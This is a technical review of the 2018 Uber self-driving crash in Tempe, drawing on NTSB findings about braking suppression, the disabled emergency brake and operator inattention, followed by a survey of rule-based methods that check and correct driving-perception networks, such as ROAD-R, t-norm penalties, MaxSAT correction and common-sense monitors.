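ATG defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require deceleration above 7 m/s² or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) above 5 m/s³. At 5 m/s³, a car takes 1.4 seconds to go from no braking to 7 m/s².

In an emergency, the software held back the brakes for one second, a delay ATG called action suppression. During that second, the software checked whether the hazard was real and calculated another path, and the human operator could take over. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the hazard remained after the delay, the software braked up to its limits, but only if this would prevent the collision. If it would not, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the collision less severe.

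The car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) when action suppression began, 1.2 seconds before impact. Its speed fell to 18.1 m/s over the next second, so it covered about 18.7 metres in that time. It covered another 3.5 metres in the last 0.2 seconds. The car was therefore about 22 metres from the point of impact when action suppression began.

The distance needed to stop from speed v at a constant deceleration a is v²/2a. From 19.3 m/s at the software's limit of 7 m/s², that is 19.3²/14, or about 26.6 metres. This could not have stopped the car in time, but applying the full 7 m/s² at once would have reduced the impact speed from 63 km/h (39 mph) to about 28 km/h. The jerk limit removed most of that benefit, because with braking building up at 5 m/s³ from the same moment, the car would still have hit her at 50 km/h or more.

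The Volvo could brake harder than the software allowed. The Tempe police found from tests on that road that it could decelerate at an average of 0.92 g, or 9 m/s². At that rate it needs about 21 metres to stop from 19.3 m/s, slightly less than the distance it had left. Brakes take a few tenths of a second to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her if it had made an emergency stop at that moment, though at a much lower speed.

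Action suppression also had a logical flaw. Stopping from speed v within a distance d takes a deceleration of v²/2d, so if an obstacle stays in the way, the necessary braking rises while the car waits. In Tempe, it rose from about 8.4 m/s² at the start of the one-second wait to about 46 m/s² at the end, when 3.5 metres were left. No road car can brake that hard. A situation that needed more than 7 m/s² before the wait needed even more afterwards, so the software could brake hard only if the hazard had eased in the meantime. Otherwise, it left the emergency to the operator.

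Removing the one-second wait alone would therefore not have saved Herzberg. The collision was already unavoidable within the software's limits, and a separate rule prevented the software from braking hard only to reduce the impact. The car needed about 42 metres to stop within both limits. A correct prediction at that distance, roughly 2.2 seconds before impact, would have been enough, but the software was still predicting that a bicycle would ride along the next lane.

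ATG told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because it worried that false alarms could cause extreme and unnecessary manoeuvres. This was a reasonable worry. Between September 2016 and March 2018, its test cars had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the test car from behind, though the NTSB doesn't say how many followed needless braking. The NTSB accepted that a short delay may make technical sense in a system under development, but found that not braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

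The NTSB's preliminary account was simpler. According to Urbanism Next's summary of it, *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010*, Uber had said that emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving. The final report shows that the software could brake fairly hard, but only under conditions that were not met in this case.

### The Volvo's own emergency brake

The Volvo came with a separate system that used its own radar and camera to detect pedestrians and cyclists, warn the driver and brake automatically. It could have acted as a check on ATG's software, but ATG had arranged for it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was on. Volvo and ATG told the NTSB that the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands.

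Volvo later simulated the crash with its system active, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at less than 16 km/h (10 mph) in the other three.

Volvo ran these simulations itself and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's pedestrian function was also designed for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed for most of the approach. But Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, got a similar result on a closed course with a real XC90 and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. At the speed of the crash, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

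### How far the crosswalk rule was to blame

In its account of the recorded data, the NTSB wrote that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, or correctly predicted her path, because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk and "the system design did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Taken literally, this means the missing crosswalk caused the wrong label. But in its analysis, the NTSB wrote that the software could detect and identify pedestrians crossing midblock, and lacked only the ability to assign them the goal of crossing there.

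The stronger claim came from documents the NTSB released two weeks before its final hearing in November 2019. NBC Boston quoted one of them as saying that the car could not classify an object as a pedestrian unless it was near a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* repeated the claim as fact. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, wrote that Uber had not programmed the car to recognise and react to jaywalkers. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same release, is closer to the final analysis. According to that report, the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks but could still predict a path from their movement.

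Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars, had also reported that the software couldn't identify pedestrians outside crosswalks. He corrected this after the hearing in *NTSB holds hearing on Uber Fatality* (2019). He wrote that the flaw in the goal rule "played no role in this crash", and that the real technical error was discarding the tracking history. He thought the software probably failed to label Herzberg a pedestrian because she was pushing a bicycle.

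Templeton's explanation fits the timeline best. The software could apply the pedestrian rule only to objects it had labelled as pedestrians, and it never gave Herzberg that label. If ATG had deleted only that rule, every row of the table would have been the same.

Some doubt remains because the NTSB did not publish how the classifier worked. If the document quoted by NBC Boston was right, the software used a person's distance from a crosswalk when choosing the label, and the assumption about crosswalks did contribute to the crash. This is less likely because the final report states that the software could identify pedestrians midblock.

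The rule could also have caused harm if the label had briefly changed to "pedestrian". With no history and no goal of crossing, the software would have had no basis for predicting that she would step into the car's lane. That may be why the NTSB still listed the missing goal, along with the wrong labels and the lost history, as a reason for the wrong prediction.

A different written assumption, that vehicles and bicycles in a lane travel along it, did affect the outcome. Because of it, the software repeatedly predicted that Herzberg would follow a path beside the car between 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact. This soft constraint holds for nearly all traffic, but not for a person wheeling a bicycle across the road.

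### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. Her phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds after.

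Herzberg was easier to see than she appears in the dark dashcam video. When police repeated the scene at night with an officer in similar clothes, the driver could see the officer from 194 metres. The investigators allowed for the curve the car was coming out of and concluded that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and react in time to avoid the crash.

Visual Expert, a website on human factors, disputes part of this conclusion and argues that some normal drivers would also have hit her. It also reports that the operator later agreed to plead guilty to endangerment.

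Operators of a system that rarely fails tend to stop watching it closely, which researchers call automation complacency. This operator had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB found that ATG had not recognised the risk of complacency or guarded against it. About five months before the crash, ATG had gone from two operators in each car to one. It seldom looked at recordings from the cameras facing the operators, and it had no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. In a statement quoted by Beene and Levin, Uber said it had safety policies and procedures, though not a formal plan.

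According to Transport Topics (2019), NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said at the hearing that the actions of the software and the operator were "symptoms of a deeper problem", the company's ineffective safety culture. The NTSB listed the effects of that culture as contributing to the crash. It also cited Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which it linked to the methamphetamine in her blood.

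ATG knew that people crossed midblock. It used motorised dummies on a closed course to train its operators to watch for them, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while testing. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. In June 2018, the city counted 66 pedestrians in one day on a 150-metre stretch around the crash site, although a nearby event probably raised the number. ATG's engineers could have known that the chance of meeting a pedestrian there was far from negligible.

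ATG had accepted that the car would not brake hard in the worst emergencies because an alert operator was supposed to do so instead. It then removed the second operator and rarely checked whether the remaining one was watching. The Volvo's emergency brake might have compensated for both the software and the operator, but ATG had switched it off.

### Changes after the crash

ATG stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018. By then, the NTSB reports, it had changed several of the rules that played a part in the crash. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. It could also assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing the road even when the pedestrian was not near a crosswalk.

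ATG removed action suppression in stages and let the car brake in an emergency even if this would only soften the impact. It also raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 m/s³, so braking could reach 7 m/s² in 0.35 seconds instead of 1.4. If the car in Tempe had followed these new braking rules from 1.2 seconds before the crash, with its earlier predictions unchanged, it would still have hit Herzberg, but at about 37 km/h instead of 63 km/h.

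The Volvo's emergency brake now stayed on during automated driving. ATG moved its own radars to another frequency, and the two companies agreed on which system would take priority when both triggered braking. ATG also put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

To test the changes, ATG ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. According to the company, the new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. It began to brake more than 4 seconds before the impact and avoided her. Steady braking of about 2.6 m/s², little more than a third of the old limit, is enough to stop in that distance.

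The company ran the simulation itself, replaying a crash that its engineers had already studied. The simulation also doesn't show which change improved the result. The new software labelled Herzberg correctly, but neither a longer tracking history nor a new goal for pedestrians would be expected to do that by itself. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* mentions that the simulated version included other changes.

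There is also little evidence about how many extra false alarms the new rules cause. ATG reported no increase in hard braking for nonexistent hazards. But when the NTSB published its findings, ATG was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. Its cars in Tempe had driven at up to 45 mph.

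## ROAD-R: measuring how often detectors break known rules

Uber's assumption that vehicles and bicycles travel along their lane was a soft constraint, and it failed in Tempe. A hard constraint, such as "a bus is never a pedestrian", has no exceptions. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) presents 243 hard constraints for a set of road videos and measures how often six detectors broke them. More than 90% of the detectors' predictions broke at least one constraint.

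### The videos and the rules

ROAD-R adds rules to an older dataset, ROAD, which has 22 videos of about eight minutes each. Annotators drew boxes around road users and traffic lights and gave each box labels from a list of 41. Ten labels name the agent, such as a pedestrian, a car or a traffic light. Nineteen name an action or signal, such as braking, waiting to cross or showing red. Twelve name a location, such as a pavement, a junction or a marked crossing. A detector scores each box on all 41 labels and assigns every label that scores above a threshold.

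Each rule is a list of labels joined by "or" (∨), some with "not" (¬) in front. At least one item must be true.

| Rule in words | Rule in logic |
|---|---|
| A traffic light cannot be red and green at once | ¬Red ∨ ¬Green |
| Anything waiting to cross is a pedestrian or a cyclist | ¬WaitToCross ∨ Pedestrian ∨ Cyclist |
| Anything pushing an object is a pedestrian | ¬PushObject ∨ Pedestrian |

Of the 243 rules, 214 each forbid a pair of labels. Two others require every box to have an agent label and every agent except a traffic light to have a location label. Most of the rest link actions to the agents that can perform them. The 41 labels can be combined in about 2.2 trillion ways, and the rules allow only about 5 million of them.

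Giunchiglia and colleagues kept a rule only if every human-labelled box in the dataset obeyed it. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings" because real pedestrians break it. They also left out the rule that nothing moves towards and away from the car at once, because some incorrect human labels broke it.

Some odd rules also passed this test. One states that a cyclist cannot brake, presumably because the annotators looked for brake lights. Another forbids red and amber together, although British traffic lights show both just before green, so a detector that correctly reported such a light would break the rule. Rules like these describe how annotators labelled 22 videos, and a developer who applied them as facts about the road would introduce errors.

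### What the violations consist of

The six detectors shared one basic design but differed in how they combined information from successive frames. The share of predictions that broke a rule was above 90% even at a threshold of 0.1, where it was lowest, and reached 99% at a threshold of 0.9. Accuracy did not predict how often a detector broke the rules. RCGRU, the most accurate of the six on the main measure, broke them more often than C2D, the least accurate.

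Some of these violations were plain contradictions. At a threshold of 0.5, each of the six detectors labelled at least one traffic light both red and green, and at least one object both a pedestrian and a cyclist.

But contradictions can't explain why the share rises with the threshold. A higher threshold removes labels, which can only reduce the number of forbidden pairs but leaves more boxes with labels missing. A box with no label above the threshold breaks exactly two rules, because it has neither an agent nor a location, and Giunchiglia and colleagues found that most predictions broke about two. Much of the 90% therefore probably comes from boxes the detector didn't fully label, which is a real fault but less alarming than labelling a traffic light both red and green.

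### A penalty during training

One remedy is to add a penalty for broken rules to the training loss. This requires turning each rule into a number that changes gradually with the detector's scores. A t-norm does this by extending "and" to values between 0 and 1. It matches ordinary "and" when both inputs are 0 or 1, and it never falls when an input rises. "Not" becomes 1 minus the score, and "or" follows because "a or b" means the same as "not (not a and not b)".

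If t is the degree to which a rule holds, the extra term in the loss is

α × the sum of (1 − t) over all rules

where α sets the weight of the rules against the ordinary label error. The rule about red and green is broken to the degree that "red and green" is true, so its penalty is just the t-norm of the two scores. Suppose a detector gives a light a score of r = 0.7 for red and g = 0.6 for green. The three common t-norms give different penalties:

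| T-norm | Penalty | Value here | Slope for red | Slope for green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | the smaller of r and g | 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | r + g − 1, or 0 if that is negative | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Product | r × g | 0.42 | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The slope, or the rate at which the penalty grows with each score, determines how strongly training pushes that score down. The Gödel version lowers only the weaker score. The Łukasiewicz version lowers both equally until they add up to 1, and the product version pushes slightly harder on the weaker score.

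None of the three contains information about which colour is right, so that has to come from the human label. Suppose the light is green. With the cross-entropy loss, the label term has a slope of −1/0.6, or about −1.7, for the green score, which pulls the score up. The Gödel penalty pushes it down with a slope of α. If α is 1, the label term is stronger and the green score rises, but if α is 10, the penalty is stronger and training lowers the correct score. Giunchiglia and colleagues tried weights of 1, 10 and 100, and 100 never gave the best result.

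No version of the penalty significantly reduced the number of predictions that broke a rule, but the Łukasiewicz version improved accuracy for four of the six detectors. Their mean average precision rose by 0.9 to 1.4 points, from starting values of about 30. It stayed the same for C2D and fell by 0.3 points for SlowFast.

The arithmetic may be part of the reason. The Łukasiewicz version computes "or" by adding the scores and capping the sum at 1. If a detector gives each of the ten agent labels a score of 0.1, the rule that every box has an agent counts as fully satisfied and the penalty is zero, even though the box has no agent at a threshold of 0.5.

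The penalty doesn't depend on human labels, so it is most useful where labels are scarce. Stoian, Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2024), in *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving*, trained a ROAD-R detector on different shares of the labelled data. With 20% of the labels, the Gödel penalty raised precision from 26.8 to 30.8. With all of them, it lowered precision by 1.2 points, while the Łukasiewicz penalty raised it by 1.0. Differences of that size mean little here, since the detector without any penalty did slightly better with 75% of the labels than with all of them. In another test, Stoian and colleagues used 10% of the data with labels and a further 10% without, and switched the penalty on only after a warm-up period. The product version of the penalty raised precision from 24.5 to 27.2.

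Stoian and colleagues also had to make the method fit in a graphics card's memory. The standard calculation stores a value for every combination of candidate box, rule and label. With tens of thousands of candidate boxes per frame, a card with 24 GB of memory could handle at most 40 rules. Most rules involve only two labels, so the researchers updated the result one label at a time and skipped the empty entries, which let them use all 243 rules.

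### Correcting the labels after prediction

The other remedy leaves the network unchanged and corrects its output. A program called a MaxSAT solver treats the 243 rules as hard constraints and the detector's 41 yes-or-no labels as preferences, with a penalty for changing each label. It finds the set of changes that satisfies every rule with the lowest total penalty. No known algorithm solves all problems of this type quickly, but with 41 labels the solver took only about a millisecond. The correction moves the score of each changed label just above or below the threshold.

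The solver's choice depends on the penalty for each change. If every change has the same penalty, the solver makes as few changes as possible. For the light with scores of 0.7 for red and 0.6 for green, deleting either label has a penalty of 1, so the solver may delete either one.

Giunchiglia and colleagues also tried penalties that reflect how reliable the detector is on each label. The penalty for deleting a label is its score multiplied by the detector's average precision for that label, and the penalty for adding one is 1 minus its score, multiplied by the same precision. Suppose red scores 0.7 and green scores 0.6, with average precisions of 0.5 and 0.3. The penalty is then 0.35 for deleting red and 0.18 for deleting green, so the solver deletes green. If the precisions are swapped, the penalties become 0.21 and 0.30, and the solver deletes red. If the light is actually red, the corrected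 output then follows the rules but wrongly reports a green light.

These penalties are based on reliability and don't account for danger. A designer could set a much higher penalty for deleting red than for deleting green, so that a doubtful light would count as red. Other evidence, such as whether the cars alongside are driving off, can sometimes settle the colour.

After correction, every prediction obeyed all 243 rules. Making the fewest possible changes lowered accuracy for all six detectors, by 0.2 to 0.4 points. With the reliability-based costs, accuracy never fell, but it rose by less than 0.2 points. The most accurate system combined the Łukasiewicz penalty with this correction and raised RCGRU from 30.78 to 31.81. The penalty alone reached 31.78, so the correction guaranteed compliance with the rules but added only 0.03 points. The researchers reported each detector's best result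 across several weights and thresholds, which inflates gains this small.

### Consistent and wrong

Under ROAD-R's rules, the fewest-changes policy can go badly wrong when a box has no label above the threshold. Turning the box into a pedestrian takes three changes, because the rules also require a pedestrian to have an action and a location. The same is true of a cyclist and every kind of vehicle. A traffic light takes only one change, because the rules do not require it to have a location or show a colour. The policy therefore always labels the box a traffic light, even if it contains a pedestrian whose score was just below the threshold. This may help to explain why the policy lowered accuracy. Marking the box as an unknown object would be safer, but ROAD-R has no such label.

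A correction can also delete a correct label and keep a wrong one. ROAD's annotators used "pushing an object" for people pushing things such as prams and bicycles, so Elaine Herzberg would have counted as a pedestrian pushing an object. Suppose a detector gives someone like her 0.8 for cyclist, 0.6 for pushing an object and 0.4 for pedestrian, along with a suitable crossing action and lane. At a threshold of 0.5 this breaks a rule, because only pedestrians push objects. The solver can either delete "pushing an object" or delete "cyclist" and add "pedestrian". It chooses the first option, which takes one change instead of two, and reports a cyclist. The reliability-based weights give the same result if the three labels are equally reliable, because the total weights of the two options are then in the ratio of 0.6 to 1.4. Flagging the broken rule and slowing the car would be safer here than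 correcting the labels.

Many errors don't break a rule. A detector that swapped red and green on every traffic light would satisfy all 243 rules, because they treat the colours alike. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) shows more generally that a set of rules may allow several ways of matching labels to things, even when a network satisfies every rule.

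Each rule also applies to a single box in a single frame, so the rules could not have caught the label changes in Tempe, and they cannot reveal a person the detector draws no box around.

### Later versions, up to 2026

ROAD-R became the subject of a public NeurIPS competition, *ROAD-R 2023* (2023), for detectors that learn from less data or are guaranteed to obey the rules. Researchers have since pursued both aims. *PiShield* (2024) provides the guarantee through a layer that developers can add to a network to make the network's output satisfy the rules for any input.

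Knowledge-Refined Prediction Sets, a method by Manas and colleagues, handles uncertainty differently. It gives each object a set of possible agents, actions and locations, large enough to contain the true label with a chosen probability. It then removes unlikely labels using a graph of which labels belong together. On ROAD and the related dataset ROAD++, this made the sets up to 80% smaller and up to 30% more consistent, while they still contained the true label at the chosen rate. When it is unclear whether a traffic light is red or green, such a method can keep both labels so that the planner can prepare for either.

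Newer correction layers are faster and can handle far more complicated rules. *CASPER* (Konathala, Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2026) treats each output as a choice among several values, such as red, amber or green. This would make many of ROAD-R's forbidden pairs unnecessary, because a light could have only one colour. Before the layer is used, a program works out which choices would later make the rules impossible to satisfy. The layer then goes through the outputs in a fixed order and gives each the highest-scoring value that the rules and earlier choices allow, so a wrong early choice can force wrong choices later.

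Konathala and colleagues tested CASPER on puzzles rather than driving. In one, a network had to draw the easiest path across a map from a computer game. On maps of 30 by 30 squares, only 6.4% of the uncorrected network's paths were valid, meaning connected and reaching the goal. With CASPER, all of them were valid, but only 12.1% were the easiest path. When the researchers trained a network with the layer and then removed it, only 9.4% of the paths were valid. As with ROAD-R's penalty, training alone did little to make the network's paths follow the rules.

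Buleshnyi, Zombori and Benedikt (2026), in *Synthetic Neurosymbolic Task Generation with Controlled Constraint Complexity*, call ROAD-R's rules very simple and generate artificial tasks with harder ones. In their tests, correcting outputs by changing as few labels as possible raised accuracy by up to 6.1 points, whereas the same policy had lowered it on ROAD-R. The results may differ because Buleshnyi and colleagues counted an output as correct only if every label was right. An output that breaks a rule is then already wrong, so correcting it can't lower the score. ROAD-R's measure scores each label separately, so a correction that removes a true label or adds a false one does lower the score. The separate labels matter for a car, since a box with the right agent but the wrong location is still useful.

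The benefit of correction also shrank as the training data grew, from 6.1 points with 400 examples to 1.7 with 16,000. With the larger training sets, an older correction layer called CCN+ did slightly worse than no correction. The best method in these tests was a network that received no rules and predicted the labels one after another, taking the earlier ones into account. On one group of tasks it raised accuracy by 7.5 points and broke the rules in 1.1% of outputs, compared with 10.5% for a network that predicted each label independently. So a network can learn many such rules from data if its design lets one label depend on another, though it isn't guaranteed to follow them.

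People wrote ROAD-R's rules by hand. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) is about translating plain-language rules into logic automatically, and its examples include rules for when a car must stop and when it may turn. Automatic translation would reduce the work of writing rules, but someone would still have to check whether each rule has exceptions.

### Testing a finished detector for missing people

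ROAD-R's rules can use only the labels a detector reports. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, found a way to test rules about things a detector doesn't report, such as arms and legs. Their main rule was that limbs and heads usually belong to a person. If an image contains an arm but the detector reports no person there, it has probably missed someone.

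Schwalbe and colleagues took two trained detectors, EfficientDet D1 and the larger Mask R-CNN, and left their weights unchanged. They attached small models to the features inside each network, one each for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles. Each model is a single layer that gives every position in the image a score for its body part. They trained these models on photographs in which annotators had already marked the joints and eyes.

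The rule then gives each pixel an alarm score. With the product t-norm, the score is a × (1 − b), where a is the body-part score and b is the score of the detector's person box at that pixel, or 0 if there is no box. For example, if the arm model gives 0.8, the alarm score is 0.08 when a person box with a score of 0.9 covers the pixel and 0.8 when there is no box. To ignore isolated pixels, the system averages the alarm scores over windows of 33 by 33 pixels, about the height of a head in the test images. The highest average is the score for the whole image.

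Schwalbe and colleagues counted an image as faulty if the detector missed at least half the pixels belonging to people in some window of that size. For EfficientDet, one setting of the alarm caught at least 98% of the faulty images, and at least 60% of its alarms were correct. With a stricter setting, at least 95% of the alarms were correct, but the alarm was guaranteed to catch only 10% of the faulty images.

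The 98% overstates how well the alarm works, because the published scores suggest that nearly 60% of EfficientDet's images were faulty. If so, an alarm on every image would have been almost as accurate. A fairer measure is how often a faulty image gets a higher alarm score than a faultless one. This was about 70% for EfficientDet and 63% for Mask R-CNN, compared with 50% by chance. The alarm was better at locating errors within images, where a missed pixel got a higher score than another pixel about 84% of the time.

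The researchers also tested the reverse rule, that a person should have at least one visible body part, to find the detectors' false alarms. Only 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's person boxes and 0.03% of EfficientDet's were false alarms. Even at the best setting, the rule couldn't catch most of them without also flagging many correct boxes.

Even so, the limb rule can point to a person for whom the detector reported no box, which ROAD-R's corrections can't do. It works only if the network's internal features respond to the person's limbs. If someone is too dark or too unusual for that, the detector and the check fail together, which is a common-cause failure. The rule is also a soft constraint, because puppets have limbs too. Schwalbe and colleagues also warn that rules about typical anatomy can reflect human bias and so protect some people less than others.

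The images with the highest alarm scores showed the researchers what kinds of mistakes each detector made. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. Mask R-CNN sometimes drew too small a box when an object in front of a person split their visible body into separate parts, and it seemed to confuse human features with those of animals and puppets. Developers can add more such images to the training data, for example by pasting objects in front of people.

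## Common-sense rules that correct a network's labels

Every rule in ROAD-R compares the labels of a single box. Human drivers also use the surroundings to correct what they think they see. A plant doesn't walk along the street, and if cars are streaming across a junction from the side, the light ahead is probably red. Such facts are nearly always soft constraints, so a program that corrects labels with them must handle exceptions. Such programs have improved a network's labels in several experiments. But some experiments gave the rules correct information that a car on the road wouldn't have, and others left out situations where the rules would cause false alarms.

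### Reasonableness monitors

Gilpin proposed in *Reasonableness Monitors* (2018) that the parts of an autonomous machine should check one another. If one part can't explain what another is doing, something has probably failed.

Gilpin (2020), in *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, describes a monitor that checks a one-sentence description of a scene, like one an image-captioning network might produce. The monitor picks out the actor, verb and object, then looks up the verb in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, to assign it to one of a few basic physical actions, such as moving, grasping or pushing. Each action has conditions. Only a person, an animal or a vehicle can move by itself, so the monitor rejects "a mailbox crosses the street". It accepts a mailbox crossing the street in a hurricane, because a hurricane can push things. Gilpin wrote hurricanes into the program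 by hand, along with earthquakes, tornadoes and floods.

The monitor misjudged 18 of the 100 sentences that Gilpin wrote to test it. Fourteen of these errors came from ConceptNet. For example, the monitor accepted a hamburger crossing the street, because ConceptNet lists a hamburger as food and food as an animal. A second version, with rules from a driving handbook, judged 24 driving plans without error. These plans were all the combinations of four traffic light states, three movements and the presence or absence of a pedestrian, so a few rules could cover every case. Gilpin also asked 100 people to rate how convincing the monitor's explanations were, and the average was 3.94 out of 5 (Gilpin, 2019, *Monitoring Opaque Learning Systems*). These ratings don't measure whether the explanations were right.

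Gilpin did not test the monitor on captions from a real network, and pointed out that such captions are often reasonable but don't match the image. A monitor that tests only plausibility would accept "a pedestrian is waiting at the crosswalk" even if nobody was there. The same mismatch affects newer driving models that write out their reasons before they act. *Drive the Thoughts* examined 150 pieces of this reasoning and found 50 unreliable, including 43 that were not properly grounded in the scene. The sample deliberately covered a wide range of scenes, so the failure rate in ordinary driving may be different.

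Gilpin also simulated the Tempe crash. One monitor flagged the camera system because its label kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Another classified the lidar's report of a large moving object as reasonable. A program that combined the two results and prioritized safety then output a decision to swerve and slow down. But Gilpin had written the camera's labels by hand and adjusted the lidar data, because the simulator couldn't show a person walking with a bicycle. In the real crash, nearly all the labels came from the lidar, and they kept changing too, so Uber's software had no steady second source of labels.

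*Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in the Traffic Domain*, a later review by Gilpin and Ilievski, blames the crash on software that dismissed the pedestrian as a false detection and lacked the common-sense knowledge that something moving in the middle of the road is probably a pedestrian. The NTSB's timeline doesn't support the claim that the software dismissed her, since it kept labelling Elaine Herzberg and predicting her path. The claim about common sense is fairer, because the software assumed unidentified objects would stay still.

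In a larger test, Gilpin took driving recordings with human-drawn labels from the nuScenes dataset and corrupted about half the objects in each frame by changing their labels or sizes. For example, when a pedestrian became a "traffic cone", the monitor rejected the label because the object was too tall. When the system reported every error that any monitor found, it judged 85.6% of 18,538 objects correctly. Combining the monitors' results, with priority for objects that might be a threat, raised this to 93.5%. But random errors are easier to catch than many real ones. A person pushing a bicycle is about the size of a cyclist, so a size check wouldn't have corrected the label "bicycle" in Tempe.

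### Rules with learned weights

Gilpin's monitors either accept a description or reject it. *Plants Don’t Walk on the Street*, by Adilova, Schulz and colleagues (2021), used weighted rules, so that a rule could count as evidence without deciding the outcome alone. The rules supported a semantic segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image, and covered pedestrians, traffic signs and traffic signals.

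The rules describe what is under and behind an object, what colours it has and which other objects are nearby. The Lamarr Institute's *Plants don't walk on the street*, a plain-language account of the study, gives the example of an object with a crosswalk under it and a traffic sign close by. Such an object is very likely a person, but it could also be a dog or part of a construction site.

The researchers wrote the rules in probabilistic soft logic, in which every statement has a truth value between 0 and 1. Suppose the condition of a rule has the value B and its conclusion has the value H. The rule holds fully if H is at least as large as B. Otherwise it adds a penalty of

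w × (B − H)²

where w is the weight of the rule. The program looks for the values of all the unknown conclusions that make the total penalty as small as possible. For each object, the values of the three classes must add up to 1.

Under one rule, an object on the road near a traffic signal is a pedestrian. In an invented example, the program gives 0.9 to "the object is on the road", 0.9 to "it is near another object" and 0.8 to "the other object is a traffic signal". The Łukasiewicz t-norm, which ROAD-R's penalties also used, combines the three values by adding them and subtracting 2, so the combined value B is 0.6. If the network's score for "pedestrian" is only 0.1, it is 0.5 less than the rule requires.

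Adilova and colleagues used the network's scores as a prior for the classes. In a simplified version with only this rule, the rule has a weight of 0.9, and departing from the network's score of 0.1 adds a penalty of (H − 0.1)². The total penalty is smallest at H = (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1)/1.9, or about 0.34. The rule more than triples the score, but the network's original score still affects the result. Other rules could raise the score further or lower it.

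A learning program chose the weights that made the human labels on the training images most probable. The rule that an object on a pavement is a pedestrian got a weight of 0.96, and the same rule for the road got 0.77. Learning the weights also tested the researchers' intuitions. The rule that an object near a traffic sign is a pedestrian got almost zero, so they discarded it. Since the rules support the pedestrian label nearly as strongly on the road as on the pavement, they don't count against that label for people who cross midblock.

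The rule "an object on the road is a pedestrian" makes sense only when the classes are limited to pedestrians, signs and signals. If cars were added, the rule would label much of the traffic as pedestrians. Adding classes therefore means rewriting existing rules as well as adding new ones.

### Where human labels replaced perception

Adilova and colleagues tested the rules on A2D2, a set of driving images from Audi, with a small network called ERFNet. They chose a weak network so that any benefit from the rules would be easy to see. The overlap between the pedestrian areas it predicted and those labelled by humans was only 26% of the total area the two covered. For signs and signals, the figure was 63%.

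They then distorted the test images with extra brightness, fog, frost or snow, each at five strengths. The network's scores dropped sharply, while the scores from the rules barely changed. As frost increased, the network and rules combined stayed stable on traffic signals and did better than the network alone.

Part of that stability came from the design of the test. The distortions didn't affect the objects' outlines, which came from human labels even in the test images, or their distances, which a separate network had estimated. Only the colours and the surfaces around each object came from the distorted images, with the segmentation network identifying the surfaces. The rules therefore always had an object's exact outline and only had to choose among three classes, while the network first had to find the object in the fog. On the road, a network that misses a pedestrian in fog usually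 misses the outline too, so the rules have no object to classify.

The test set also had only about 20 pedestrians, compared with about 2,000 traffic signs, so the results provide little evidence about pedestrians. Some of the distortions helped the rules by accident. Snow and brightness add white to an image, and several of the sign rules check for white, so the confidence of these rules rose as the image got worse.

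Adilova and colleagues call their study initial and acknowledge that they skipped the laborious step of finding the objects. A working system would have to get the objects from sources such as lidar, which also make mistakes. The researchers add that rules for a particular car and its sensors would need several rounds of revision.

### Inferring a red light from other cars

A group at the University of Texas at Dallas used a different kind of common sense, the behaviour of other drivers. One of its earlier systems, *AUTO-DISCERN* (2021), made every driving decision with written rules. The paper gives the example of a car that misreads a 35 speed limit sign as 85. A rule that 85 is too high for a city can expose the mistake.

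Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, leave most of the work to neural networks and use rules only to correct them. The system has five steps:

1. Neural networks process the camera images. One draws a map of the vehicles and lanes as seen from above, one determines whether a red light applies to the car, and one classifies each nearby vehicle's movement, such as turning left or changing lanes. A further program looks for groups of vehicles that make the same movement in the same place within 20 seconds. Two vehicles are enough for a group.
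2. The researchers write rules that link such group movements to their possible causes.
3. A program in Prolog, a language for logical rules, compares the movements with the lights and obstacles that the networks have reported, and looks for broken rules.
4. The program assumes that the group movement is real. If a rule is broken, the error must then be in the reported light or obstacle.
5. The program changes that report so that the scene is consistent again.

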